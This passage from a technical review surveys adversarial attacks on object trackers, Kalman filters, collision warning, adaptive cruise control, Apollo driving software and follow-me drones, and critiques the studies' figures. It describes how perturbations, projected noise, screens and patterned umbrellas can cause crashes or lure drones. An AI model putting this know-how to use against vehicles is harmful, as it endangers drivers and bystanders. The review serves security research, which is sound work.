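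In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked five such trackers in two ways. One attack, query flooding, exploits the limit on how many queries a tracker can carry forward. The perturbation raises the confidence of unused queries toward 1 and makes them resemble objects from the previous frame, so that they take the places of real tracks.

The other attack, memory corruption, targets the queries of real objects. If $\mathbf h^t$ is the vector for an object in frame $t$, the attacker changes the image to reduce

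$$\mathbb E\big[\cos(\mathbf h^t,\mathbf h^{t-1})\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\,\lVert\mathbf h^t\rVert^2$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Lowering it makes the object's new vector unlike its old one, so the tracker no longer recognises the object. Lowering the vector's length removes the information it carries. Lowering the cosine causes most of the damage. On Samba, a tracker with a state-space model as its memory, the full attack reduced HOTA from 62.9 to 48.0, but without the cosine term HOTA fell only to 61.6.

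The table gives HOTA on MOT17, a set of pedestrian videos with about 21 people per frame. Each perturbation lasted one frame and changed pixel values by at most 8 out of 255. Daedalus is an older attack that fills an image with false boxes but does not target the tracker.

| Tracker | No attack | Hijacking | F&F | Daedalus | Memory corruption | Query flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
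| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 56.3 | 55.6 | 39.2 | 46.8 | 39.3 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 55.9 | 54.5 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 41.4 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 57.4 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 48.0 | 45.5 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 40.0 | 41.7 | 37.3 |

Hijacking and F&F did less damage than the new attacks on four of the five trackers. On MOTR, the results of all five attacks were within a point of one another. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that attacks built around Kalman filters do not transfer well. The comparison is somewhat unfair to hijacking, because it needed two to three frames on average in the original experiment and was given only one here.

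Daedalus, which only floods the tracker with false boxes, also did about as well as query flooding on MOTR, MOTRv2 and MeMOTR. Attacking the memory had the clearest advantage on the MOT20 videos, which have about 150 people per frame. Memory corruption reduced MeMOTR's HOTA on these videos from 69.6 to 37.7, while Daedalus reduced it to 62.5. The MOT20 results need some care because one entry for Samba is impossible. The table gives a HOTA of 46.9, but the listed detection score of 12.4 and association score of 66.3 allow at most 28.7.

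In one illustrated sequence, a single altered frame made MeMOTR drop every track. The images that followed were clean, but it tracked nobody for several frames and began new tracks only 15 frames after the attack. A failure of that length would barely lower the average score over a video of several hundred frames, so the scores in the table presumably reflect repeated attacks.

Bouzidi and colleagues are only partly right to argue that trackers with separate detection and matching contain such errors better because they match objects afresh in every frame. A Kalman filter also carries its state forward, and hijacking works because a false speed survives into later frames. For a linear filter, though, the error recursion gives the rate at which an accepted error fades once the correct detections return. No comparable formula exists for these networks. The study did not test a Kalman-filter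 tracker under the same conditions, so it shows that learned queries are vulnerable but not whether they are more vulnerable than a Kalman filter. The trackers output boxes without speeds, so the study has no results on speed error.

These attacks require the tracker's weights, and computing one perturbation took about three seconds on a high-end consumer graphics card. The supplement to *Out of Sight, Out of Track* tests whether perturbations computed on one tracker also work against others. Query flooding computed on MOTRv2 and applied to three frames reduced that tracker's HOTA from 60.0 to 28.0. The same perturbations reduced HOTA from 58.2 to 44.8 on CO-MOT, which has a similar detector, and from 67.4 to 60.1 on MeMOTR, which has a different kind of memory.

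Bouzidi and colleagues also tested simulated camera interference in place of arbitrary pixel changes. Sound at about 26 kHz can disturb the motion sensor of an image stabiliser and blur the picture, and electromagnetic pulses can turn rows of pixels into coloured stripes. Corrupting the tracker's memory with blur over three frames reduced MeMOTR's HOTA on MOT17 to 58.4, a much smaller drop than the digital attack caused in one frame. MOTR's HOTA fell to 45.1, as low as under the digital attack. The researchers based the limits on the blur and stripes on earlier measurements of real cameras, but ran the attacks only in software.

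### Learned Kalman filters

A less radical design keeps the Kalman filter's prediction and correction steps but uses a neural network to compute the gain. KalmanNet, published in 2022, is the best-known example. Its recurrent network, which has an internal memory, computes the gain from the innovation, the filter's recent corrections, and the change between the last two measurements. Training adjusts the network until the filter's state estimates are close to the true states.

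In KalmanNet, unlike in an ordinary Kalman filter, a false detection changes the gain as well as the estimate, both in that frame and, through the network's memory, in later ones. A network that had learned to reduce the gain after sudden jumps might limit the damage. But an attacker who knew the network could look for a sequence of boxes that raises the gain when a higher gain would increase the error.

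*Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design for cars. An earlier evaluation had found the original KalmanNet less accurate and less stable than conventional filters on automotive radar data. The new version has separate network parts for camera, lidar and radar, and adjusts to the object's type and motion. On nuScenes, a large set of driving recordings, its average speed errors along the two axes were 0.91 and 0.35 metres per second, against 2.07 and 1.20 for an unscented Kalman filter, a conventional filter for nonlinear motion. Mehrfard and colleagues did not tune the conventional filter closely to the data, and that filter had the smaller sideways speed error on a second dataset.

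Better accuracy on ordinary data does not imply resistance to attack. The test sequences followed annotated objects, so the filter did not have to choose between competing detections, a step that many attacks corrupt. The network also predicted far more scatter than there usually was. On nuScenes, the median squared Mahalanobis distance of the position innovations was 0.22, whereas a well-calibrated filter would give about 1.3. A gate based on the predicted scatter would be too wide, which would let an attacker shift a box further without the filter rejecting it.

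Mehrfard and colleagues did not test the filter under attack, and no one appears to have published an attack on KalmanNet or its descendants. The closest evidence comes from a small neural estimator that Zhang and colleagues trained against worst-case disturbances, but it took no camera input and had no memory that an attacker could corrupt.

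## Closed-loop simulations: when a false estimate drives a warning or a vehicle

In a closed loop, the machine acts on its estimate and its movement changes the next image, so a wrong estimate has consequences that it would not have on recorded video. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers, that static benchmarks rarely capture how an error in perception spreads through planning and control.

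Cruise control is a simple example. Suppose the controller aims for a gap of 20 metres to the car ahead, but the estimated gap is always $b$ metres too long:

$$\hat d = d + b$$

The controller closes in until $\hat d = 20$, so the real gap settles at $20 - b$. An error of 5 metres only reduces the gap to 15 metres, while an error of 20 metres causes a collision. On a recording, both would appear only as constant position errors.

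The loop can also change the error, because the car ahead fills more of the image as the gap closes. That may help the detector recover, or give the attacker more pixels to alter.

### A collision warning that comes too late

*Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that alerts a driver who is about to hit the vehicle ahead. The CARLA simulator supplies a colour image, a depth image and radar readings 20 times per second. A YOLOv2 detector draws boxes around vehicles in the colour image. The software reads each vehicle's distance from the depth image at the centre of its box and calculates its speed from the change in distance since the previous frame. The radar measures distance and speed directly.

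A Kalman filter tracks the most important object, which here is the only vehicle ahead. The filter's state holds the vehicle's distance, relative speed and acceleration, both along and across the road. The camera and the radar each measure distance and speed in both directions, so each measurement has eight numbers.

The warning depends on the estimated distance $d$ and relative speed $v$, which is negative when the gap is closing. The light is green if $v \ge 0$. If $v$ is negative, the light is red when

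$$d \le -1.2\,v + \frac{v^2}{0.8\,g}$$

and yellow otherwise, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the distance the gap shrinks during a reaction time of 1.2 seconds. The second is the distance needed to remove the closing speed by braking at $0.4g$. The simulated driver brakes after 24 frames of red (1.2 seconds) and releases the brake after 24 frames without red.

In one scenario, the driver's car travels at 27 metres per second and approaches a car travelling at 17. Normally the warning light turns red at frame 98 and the driver brakes at frame 122, with 14.57 metres left and 12.76 needed to avoid a crash. The attacker tries to turn the first ten red frames green. The driver brakes half a second later than normal, with 9.58 metres left, and hits the other car at a relative speed of about 5 metres per second. Because the normal margin is less than 2 metres, suppressing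 four red frames would be enough to cause a crash.

In the other scenario, the car ahead is pulling away at 1 metre per second and a third car follows 7 metres behind. The attacker tries to produce a false red light for 40 frames, which makes the driver brake for two seconds. This shrinks the gap behind by 7.84 metres, enough for a crash if the third car's driver is distracted. The third car is following only a quarter of a second behind.

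### Why the attacker has to plan

An attacker who waits until the light is about to turn red has to overcome the filter's whole history of correct readings at once. One who starts earlier can move the estimate gradually, but must avoid changing the light too soon. Ma and colleagues therefore choose the whole series of changes $\boldsymbol\delta_t$ together:

$$\min_{\boldsymbol\delta}\ \sum_t \lVert\boldsymbol\delta_t\rVert^2$$

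The attack must produce the attacker's chosen warning light during the target frames and leave the original light unchanged before them. The attacker may not change the radar readings. In the altered camera readings, distances must stay between 0 and 75 metres and velocities between −30 and 30 metres per second. An optional limit $\Delta$ caps each change.

Because future measurements are unknown, the attacker uses model predictive control. In every frame, the algorithm uses the latest measurement and the filter's own motion model to forecast the remaining measurements, calculates the full series of changes and applies only the first. To make the problem easier to solve, Ma and colleagues replace the curved boundary between red and yellow with straight lines and heavily penalize violations of the light constraints instead of forbidding them.

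The table compares this method with a greedy attack, which pushes the camera's distance and speed readings as far as the limits allow in every frame. The results are without a limit $\Delta$. Total change is the sum of the squared changes in distance (in metres) and speed (in metres per second).

| Goal and method | Planning time | Target frames with the wrong light for the attacker | Earlier lights changed | Total change |
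|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress warning, planned | none | 1 of 10 | – | 7,100 |
| Suppress warning, planned | 1.25 s | 0 of 10 | 0 | 4,400 |
| Suppress warning, greedy | 1.25 s | 0 of 10 | 23 | 130,000 |
| False warning, planned | none | 3 of 40 | – | 33,000 |
| False warning, planned | 1.25 s | 1 of 40 | 14 | 76,000 |
| False warning, greedy | 1.25 s | 0 of 40 | 25 | 170,000 |

The false warning caused a crash only when the attack used planning. Without planning, the first three target frames stayed green, and the driver braked too briefly for the car behind to hit. The suppressed warning would have led to a crash even without planning. Ma and colleagues count that unplanned attack as a failure because one frame stayed red, but their simulated driver does not brake after a single red frame.

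The greedy attack also produced the lights the attacker wanted, but it required larger changes and caused earlier signs of trouble. In the false-warning scenario, it turned green lights red before the target frames, while the planned attack only turned them yellow. In the other scenario, it turned yellow lights green. Many drivers would never see that change because, as Ma and colleagues note, many production cars display only the red warning.

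To create the false warning, the planned attack raised the camera's speed reading for about half a second and then cut it sharply. The drop registered in the filter as hard braking. The filter's acceleration estimate went from 8.1 to −16 metres per second squared in one frame and then stayed near −30, roughly three times what a car's brakes can achieve. The attack's limits cover distance and speed but not acceleration, so a simple plausibility check on acceleration would have detected the attack.

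Suppressing the warning also took large changes. The attacker obtained no green frames with $\Delta$ at 14, four with $\Delta$ at 16, and all ten with $\Delta$ at 18. A speed change of 18 metres per second makes a car approaching at 10 appear to pull away at 8, while the radar still reports the true speed. The change probably has to be this large because the radar measurements move the estimate back toward the true speed. If the filter weighted both sensors equally, the camera would have to report the car pulling away at 10 for the average to reach zero. The attack is hidden from a driver watching the lights, but a system that compared the two sensors could easily detect it.

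The attack makes all these changes directly to the filter's inputs and never produces an altered image, a step Ma and colleagues leave to future work. That step would be difficult with this set-up, because perturbing the colour image can only move or remove the box. The distance would still come from the depth image, at the point where the box's centre landed.

The loop is also only partly closed, because the simulated car's braking never changed a later measurement. Ma and colleagues recorded the measurements without any braking, applied the attack to the recording, and then used the driver's delay and the remaining distance to calculate whether the car would crash.

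### Altering the image while the vehicle moves

Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2021), in *Learning Image Attacks toward Vision Guided Autonomous Vehicles*, altered the camera images inside a running simulation. In two scenarios, they diverted a drone that was steering toward a car. In the third, which used a Kalman filter, they tried to make a self-driving car lose track of the car it was following.

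The attack runs as malicious software between the camera and the detector. A generator network alters each image, changing pixel values by at most 10 or 20 out of 255 in the experiments. Yoon and colleagues trained the generator, using a copy of the victim's detector, so that the detector reports a false car at a chosen place and misses the real ones. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the place using a running summary of past images, so it can take motion into account.

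Training the generator in advance makes the attack fast enough for a moving vehicle. The control loop ran every 100 milliseconds, and the generator took 7 milliseconds per image, compared with 307.5 for ten steps of the usual optimisation.

The following car steered using a bounding box smoothed by a Kalman filter with a constant-velocity model. After 40 training episodes, Yoon and colleagues compared ten normal runs with ten attacked ones. The score, meant to reflect loss of tracking, was 100 for a collision and 0 for reaching the 500-step limit. The attacker also earned a reward during the run that increased with the distance between the cars.

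Normal runs scored 1.48 on average (standard deviation 0.14), and attacked runs scored 70.9 (standard deviation 44.4). The attacked scores vary widely because some runs crashed and others ended safely. Seven collisions scoring 100 and three other runs scoring about 3 would produce almost exactly these figures. If that is what happened, the crash rate was 70%, but with ten runs the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 89%.

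The difference from normal driving is statistically significant, so an image perturbation can cause crashes even when a filter smooths the boxes. Yoon and colleagues did not report the filter's position and speed errors or results for the same car without a filter, so it is unclear whether the filter made the attack harder. A car that loses its target can also fall behind instead of crashing, but the score mostly reflects collisions, so it is a poor measure of how often that happened.

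### Choosing the moment to attack

*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports roughly 2,000 simulations of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, with cameras and lidar. The attack, RoboTack, makes a vehicle or pedestrian appear to move out of the car's path, move into it or disappear. It shifts bounding boxes by no more than one standard deviation of the detector's ordinary error, so each shift looks like noise, but shifts in the same direction add up in the filter.

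RoboTack uses a small neural network to predict how much safety margin an attack would remove and to time the attack. It forced emergency braking in 640 of 851 runs (75.2%) and caused crashes in 299 of 568 (52.6%). Attacks with random targets, start times and durations forced emergency braking in 3 of 131 runs and caused no crashes. The study counts a safety margin below 4 metres as a crash because the simulator stopped at that distance.

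The comparison overstates the benefit of timing because about half of RoboTack's 568 runs involved pedestrians, and 83% of those ended in a crash, while the random attacks took place in traffic with other vehicles. RoboTack still caused crashes in 64 of the 286 runs that targeted vehicles, or 22%. Hiding a pedestrian took 14 consecutive frames, just under a second, while hiding a vehicle took 48.

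Jha and colleagues describe how to compute altered pixels, but they say they implemented the attack with fault injection, which inserts errors into running software. The crash rates may therefore come from simulations in which the software shifted the bounding boxes directly, without altering the pixels.

In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, by altering its camera images in the CARLA simulator. OpenPilot's neural network estimates the distance and speed of the car ahead from the image, and a Kalman filter can combine these estimates with radar data. In each run, the car approached a slower one from 75 metres behind at 60 miles per hour.

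The attack changes pixels only on the car ahead, by at most 1.5% of the brightness range, to make that car appear farther away. It starts when the gap is closing and is shorter than a safe following time of two to three seconds. The attack can keep up with the camera because it starts each new perturbation from the previous one, shifted and resized to fit the car's new position.

Zhou and colleagues ran each of four attacks 1,000 times, then added a simulated driver, limits on acceleration and automatic emergency braking. The driver reacted 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible abnormality. They limited Auto-PGD, an existing optimisation method, to five steps per image.

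| Timing | Change to the image | Crashes without safeguards | Crashes with driver and independent braking camera | Crashes with driver, braking disabled or on the attacked camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Optimised continuously | 100% | 48.7% | 82.6% |
| Chosen | Auto-PGD | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen | Random | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Optimised continuously | 3.5% | not tested | not tested |

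The same kind of perturbation caused crashes in 100% of runs when applied at chosen times and in 3.5% when applied at random times. Duration may explain some of the difference, since the attacks at random times lasted at most 2.5 seconds, while those at chosen times lasted as long as the situation required.

Random changes had little effect even at close range. On recorded highway video, they shifted the estimated distance by an average of 0.7 metres when the car ahead was within 20 metres, which is small compared with the more than 4 metres that OpenPilot normally keeps. Optimised changes produced an average error of 3.7 metres when the car ahead was more than 80 metres away and 18.7 metres when it was within 20. In a closed loop, the error that makes the car accelerate would therefore tend to grow as it gets closer to the car ahead.

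### Large errors without a crash, and small errors with one

Emergency braking made some of the largest disturbances less dangerous. Zhou and colleagues also tested an attack that bypasses the camera and sends false acceleration commands. This attack caused crashes in 81.9% of runs without emergency braking and 20.3% of runs with it. The commands changed the car's speed abruptly, but the distance estimate stayed correct and triggered the brakes.

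Another test separated the image attack's effect on driving from its effect on emergency braking. The researchers replayed the control commands recorded during the attack but gave the emergency braking system unaltered images. The crash rate was 34.5%, compared with 82.6% when the braking system used the attacked images. The false distance therefore causes harm both by making the car accelerate and by delaying the brakes.

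It is harder to explain why 48.7% of attacks succeeded when the braking system had its own, unaltered camera. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the gradual approach delays braking until too little time remains. Yet under their braking rule, a car travelling at 60 miles per hour brakes fully once it is 2.7 seconds from a collision. At a closing speed of 25 miles per hour, the car is then about 30 metres away, and full braking at $1g$ would remove the difference in speed within about 6 metres.

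The 82.6% crash rate depends on the simulated driver not noticing the altered pixels. By default, the driver notices a perturbation only if its mean size exceeds 15%. The crash rate was the same at any threshold above 1.5%, but it fell to 20.4% at a threshold of 1% and to zero at 0.5%.

Small errors cause the most trouble when they persist or change in a consistent direction. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) simulated false readings of a car's own speed. A Kalman filter failed to remove small, sustained biases, and the gap to the car ahead grew, then shrank almost to zero. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), an attacker corrupts the position data that vehicles share, shifting a vehicle's reported position by no more than 0.5 metres in any frame. The study found similar rates of dangerous driving across different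 traffic-prediction models, because the attack works mainly by corrupting the track.

A position error of only half a metre can cause a serious speed error if it develops quickly. If the estimated position shifts 0.5 metres sideways in half a second, the vehicle appears to be moving sideways at 1 metre per second. A planner that extrapolates this motion for three seconds predicts that the vehicle will be 3 metres to one side, almost a full lane away. However, neither of these 2026 attacks altered a camera image, so they show what a false estimate can do, but not that small changes to an image can produce it.

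The size of the error also depends on the robot's location. *GUARDIAN* (2026) simulated a robot that estimates its state from landmarks and found that the same measurement disturbance causes larger state errors where the landmarks give poorer information. A standard safety controller that did not account for this difference failed to keep every simulated path safe.

None of these studies reports detector error, state error and vehicle outcome for the same set of runs. Wu and colleagues used CARLA but reported only tracking scores. Zhou and colleagues came closest, with simulations in different weather and lighting. The network's distance estimates were off by 9.8 to 14.3 metres, and every run ended in a crash. But they show the filter's combined camera and radar estimate for only one example, in which the radar reduced the error without preventing the collision. No one has therefore yet measured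 how much error a filter must pass on before a vehicle crashes.

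## Physical experiments on cars, cameras and drones

The simulated attacks on driving systems changed pixels or bounding boxes in software. In physical trials, researchers instead change something in front of a real camera, such as the light on a wall, a screen on the back of a car or the pattern on an umbrella, and run the tracker on the resulting images.

### From a pattern to pixels

Distance decides how much of a pattern reaches the camera's sensor. In a simple camera model, an object of width $s$ at distance $d$ covers

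$$p=\frac{f\,s}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If $f$ is 1,000, a patch 60 centimetres wide covers 60 pixels at 10 metres but only 12 at 50 metres, so fine detail disappears. Seen from 60 degrees to one side, the patch also appears half as wide.

A printed patch reflects ambient light, so it dims at dusk, while a projected or on-screen pattern loses contrast in sunlight. Printers and screens reproduce only some colours, and the camera then adjusts exposure and colour and often compresses the image.

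Timing is also harder to control outdoors. In tests on recorded video, the attacker could assign each perturbation to a particular frame. A real screen and camera run on separate clocks, so a pattern displayed for one frame may blend with the picture that follows it.

A pattern usually has to be large, strong or both to work under these conditions. The trials described here used visible lights and objects, so they do not show that an imperceptible perturbation would work outdoors.

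### AttrackZone and the drifting search window

*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) describes AttrackZone, an attack that uses a projector against Siamese trackers. A Siamese tracker follows one object by its appearance and needs no estimate of its speed. It stores a picture of the object, called the template, and searches each new frame in a window centred on the object's last box. A neural network compares the window with the template and produces a heatmap that scores each location as target or background. The tracker uses the highest scores to place its new box.

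An error therefore carries over from one frame to the next through the position of the search window. Suppose the window extends 100 pixels to either side of its centre, and projected noise moves the box 10 pixels to the right in every frame. After five frames, a stationary object is still inside the window, and the tracker can return to it if the noise stops. After ten frames, the object's centre is at the edge of the window. A few frames later, the object is outside the window, and the tracker cannot find it again without a wider search, even if the projector is turned off.

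AttrackZone raises the scores at a location the attacker chooses and lowers them on the real object. Muller and colleagues restricted the noise to surfaces a projector can reach, which excludes the sky and glass. In the successful physical trials, the area available for projection averaged about 62% of the camera's view. They designed the noise to be hard to notice but did not test whether people nearby would see it.

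The researchers also accounted for victim systems that smooth the tracker's boxes with a Kalman filter. Their software ran such a filter on the hijacked boxes and discarded any pattern whose effect the filter mostly removed. Splitting a large movement into small steps helps an attacker pass this check, for the same reason that a constant-velocity filter accepts a steady drift. The researchers used the filter only to select patterns and did not report position or speed errors from its output.

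Muller and colleagues tested three related Siamese trackers in four settings.

| Setting | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Noise added digitally to 15 standard test videos | 95.5% |
| Noise added to 15 scenes from the CARLA simulator | 91.1% |
| Projected noise, computed in advance | 89% |
| Projected noise, computed during the drive | 80.8% |

The paper's headline success rate of 92% equals the average of the first three rows, so it apparently leaves out the hardest setting. The 80.8% may also be slightly too high, because two of the results behind it are 88.3%, a rate that is impossible with six attacks. If both should be 83.3% (five out of six), the average falls to 79.7%.

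The physical trials consisted of about 50 attacks. In most, a truck or sedan drove ahead of the camera car, and in a few, a person entered a building watched by a security camera. The researchers ran all three trackers on the resulting video to test whether noise computed for one tracker worked on another. It usually did, but all three use the same basic image network, so this is weak evidence that the noise would work on unrelated trackers.

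An attack typically needed 10 to 100 frames, or 0.3 to 3 seconds at 30 frames per second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4 to 42 metres. Some attacks needed hundreds of frames. When the attacker computed the noise during the drive, the projector showed only about 2.5 new patterns per second, so each pattern had to work for about 12 camera frames while the scene changed.

Ambient light, including the tail lights of the car ahead, washed out the noise in half of the failed attacks that used precomputed patterns. In the other half, the scene had changed since the researchers computed the noise, for example because another car drove past. Muller and colleagues say that ordinary headlights and brake lights do not generally stop the attack, but that a daytime attack would need a much more powerful projector.

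An attack that made an object appear to move out of the way counted as successful once the hijacked box no longer overlapped its original region. An attack that made an object appear to move into the way succeeded once the box crossed the middle of the image. These criteria measure position in the image, not in metres on the road, and ignore speed. The trackers did not control the car, so the trials do not show that a car would have braked or crashed.

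### ControlLoc on the road

Driving software has to track many objects at once. In *Towards the Practicality of the Adversarial Attack on Object Tracking* (2023), Ma, Wang and colleagues say they know of no driving system that directly uses a Siamese single-object tracker. Two open-source systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI, instead use the kind of tracker that Jia and colleagues had hijacked on recorded video.

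The same group, which is separate from the one that studied collision warnings, then tested tracker hijacking on the road. In *ControlLoc* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues argue that the original experiment demonstrated the idea but not a working perturbation, because Jia and colleagues specified the false boxes by hand. When Ma, Wang and colleagues reproduced the perturbation method from the original paper's appendix, it succeeded in 20.7% of digital tests and none of the physical ones. Qi Alfred Chen is an author of both papers, so this is partly self-criticism.

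The preprint of *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports trials with printed patches 29 inches square on the back of a sedan. The attack succeeded in 77.5% of 40 video clips. The success rate was 85% on a bright rooftop and 70% in the dimmer interior of a parking structure.

The published version uses a 32-inch monitor instead and says that static patches, such as printed ones, are not enough, because hijacking has to first shift the vehicle's box and then hide it. It does not explain how this fits with the preprint's 77.5%, so the evidence that printed patches work is weaker than that figure suggests.

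The monitor played an ordinary advertisement containing four altered frames, one to shift the vehicle's box and three to hide it. The researchers drove toward the target vehicle at constant speed and recorded it with a camera set up like Apollo's. They tried four parallel paths about a metre apart, three light conditions and six backgrounds, with five clips for each combination. Apollo's detector and tracker then processed the 360 clips.

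The table gives the average success rate over the six backgrounds. The attack was meant to move the target out of the camera car's way on paths 1 and 2, and into the car's way on paths 3 and 4.

| Path | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 53% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 80% | 97% | 87% |
| 4 | 77% | 100% | 80% |

The overall average was 79%. It was lowest, at 61%, on path 1, which appears to be the path closest to directly behind the target. A driving system that lost the vehicle from there would be most likely to hit it. The monitor worked best under cloud because sunlight made its picture look dim and darkness made it glare. The printed patches had worked better in bright light, as expected, because they only reflect light.

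In the digital tests, ControlLoc succeeded 98.1% of the time across four detectors and four trackers. The most direct comparison uses the Apollo detector and tracker, against which it succeeded 95% of the time in digital tests and 79% on the road. The scenes also differed, so the physical conditions may not account for the whole drop.

Apollo did not drive the car in these trials. To study collisions, Ma and colleagues measured how the hijacked tracks moved in the road videos and reproduced that movement in a simulator where Apollo was driving. The simulated attacks caused a collision in 72.1% of runs when they shifted a vehicle's tracked position out of the car's path, and an unnecessary emergency stop in 82.9% when they shifted it into the path. The paper's abstract gives 72.5% and 96.3% for these outcomes, with no explanation for the difference.

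The simulations seem to start from hijacks that have already succeeded. If so, the chance that an attempt to move a vehicle out of the way causes a collision is closer to 51%, because only 70.5% of those attempts succeeded on the road.

The car's speed can change the outcome of both kinds of attack. At low speed, the false track may expire before the car reaches the real vehicle, which gives Apollo time to track the vehicle again. At high speed, the car may drive past before a false track has moved far enough into its lane to make it brake.

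### FlyTrap and the box that shrinks

Some drones can follow a person the user chooses while keeping a constant distance. In *FlyTrap* (2026), Xie, Fakih and colleagues attacked such drones with a patterned umbrella. The tracker draws a box around the person, and in the most common design the drone moves forward or backward to keep that box the same size. A smaller box normally means the person has moved away. If the umbrella's pattern makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella, the drone flies closer.

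The camera model gives the distance at which the drone would stop. Let $s_p$ be the height of the person and $s_u$ that of the umbrella, and let $r$ be the fraction of the umbrella's height that the false box covers. A drone that started at distance $d_0$ stops when the false box has grown to the size of the original one:

$$\frac{f\,s_u\,r}{d}=\frac{f\,s_p}{d_0}\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac{s_u}{s_p}\,r\,d_0$$

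For example, a drone might start 12 metres from a person who is 1.7 metres tall and has an umbrella 1 metre across. If the box covers the whole umbrella, the drone stops 7.1 metres away, because the umbrella is smaller than the person. If the box covers half of the umbrella, the drone stops at 3.5 metres. To bring the drone within 0.5 metres, the box has to shrink to about 7% of the umbrella's height.

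A pattern that fixes the box on one area brings the drone only to within a certain distance. Xie and colleagues designed a different pattern, with smaller structures inside larger ones. As the drone approaches and the camera picks up finer detail, the box moves to a smaller area, so the drone keeps moving closer.

The researchers first tested printed umbrellas on a drone they had built, using four open-source trackers whose weights they knew. For safety, the drone did not fly. An operator carried it toward the umbrella until the tracker's box returned to its original size. This reproduces the feedback between distance and box size, but not the drone's speed, braking or response to wind. The person and the location were also the same as in the videos used to design the patterns.

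The researchers ran seven trials for each combination of tracker and pattern, with starting distances from 6 to 12 metres. Every trial ended within 9 metres, the assumed range of a net gun, but some had also started within that range, which makes the 100% success rate less impressive. Getting within 0.5 metres, which the researchers counted as a crash, was a much harder test. The patterns with nested structures passed it in all seven trials on both trackers for which the researchers had printed them, and the other patterns never did.

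### Three commercial drones

Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones whose software they could not inspect: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. Each drone made ten flights. The table shows how many flights ended within each distance of the person holding the umbrella.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
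| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

The dashes mark distances the drone already met at the start. With so few flights, the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate is about 26% to 88% for the Neo and 44% to 97% for the HoverAir, so the results do not show which of the two is more vulnerable. The Mini 4 Pro never crashed, but it started six times as far away. In a separate demonstration, the researchers lured a Mini 4 Pro closer and caught it with a net gun.

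Only one of the printed patterns fooled all three drones. It lacked the nested structures, so the commercial flights did not test the design that had worked best on the researchers' own drone. Other umbrellas failed, which suggests that the pattern mattered and that opening an umbrella was not enough.

The successful pattern contained a shape like a small standing person, so the drones may have been following what looked like a smaller human figure. If so, an ordinary picture of a person might have a similar effect. In digital tests on the open-source trackers, a photograph of the person being followed scored slightly higher on average than FlyTrap's patterns without nested structures (36.0% against 33.9%), but its score fell to 12.6% when both the person and the location were different.

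The Mini 4 Pro's controller screen showed the tracking box shrinking onto part of the umbrella. In one recorded flight, the drone was then moving forward at 5 metres per second and descending at 2.5. This is good evidence that the false box caused the approach, but the recorded speeds are the drone's own, and the screen does not show the software's speed estimate for the person.

The rest of the explanation is inference. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Neo and the HoverAir crashed because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracking state. The trials don't show whether any of the three drones uses a Kalman filter, how they estimate distance, or how they combine the camera with other sensors. If a filter tracked box size, a sudden shrinkage could give the target a false speed away from the drone and make the drone fly forward, but a controller that responded only to the current box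 would also make it fly forward.

### How the trials compare

| | AttrackZone | ControlLoc | FlyTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | Siamese, one object | Detector with Kalman filter and overlap matching | One object, with distance controlled by box size |
| Attacker's knowledge | A related open-source tracker and roughly the camera's view | The detector's weights and the tracker's matching rule | The tracker's weights, or no internal details for the commercial drones |
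| What people nearby could see | Projected noise | A screen with a few altered frames | A patterned umbrella |
| Did the estimate control a real machine? | No | No, only in simulation | Yes, for the commercial drones |
| Position result | Whether the box moved far enough in the image | Whether the vehicle lost its track, and how far the false track moved | Final distance between drone and person |
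| Speed error reported | No | No, although the false track's speed served as input to the simulation | No |

Success rates for AttrackZone and ControlLoc were moderately lower in physical tests than in digital ones. In both studies, however, the researchers chose the equipment and recorded in controlled settings, and they did not test how often an attack would work on a street they had not prepared.

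FlyTrap's attack appears to work better in physical tests than in digital ones. The pattern that fooled the commercial drones scored an average of only 18.2% when Xie and colleagues transferred it digitally between open-source trackers. But that score is averaged over strict limits on box size and confidence, while a flight counts as a success if the drone ends up close enough. A box that always covered half the umbrella could score as little as 50% and still halve the drone's distance.

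The drone flights are the only tests of finished commercial products in these studies. Ma and colleagues did not test a commercial driving system, and they cite earlier research in which attacks on traffic-sign recognition generally had little effect on commercial cars. They suggest, based on a published account of a Tesla patent, that Tesla's short-term memory for hidden objects may be vulnerable to hijacking because it resembles a tracker that keeps unmatched tracks.

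## Experiments on robots that estimate their own position

A robot that follows an object gets a new measurement of the object's position whenever its detector finds it. A robot that estimates its own position from camera images often has no such measurement. In visual odometry, software compares each image with the previous one, estimates how the camera moved in between, and adds that motion to the last position. If step $i$ has an error of $b_i$ along one axis, the position error after $k$ steps is

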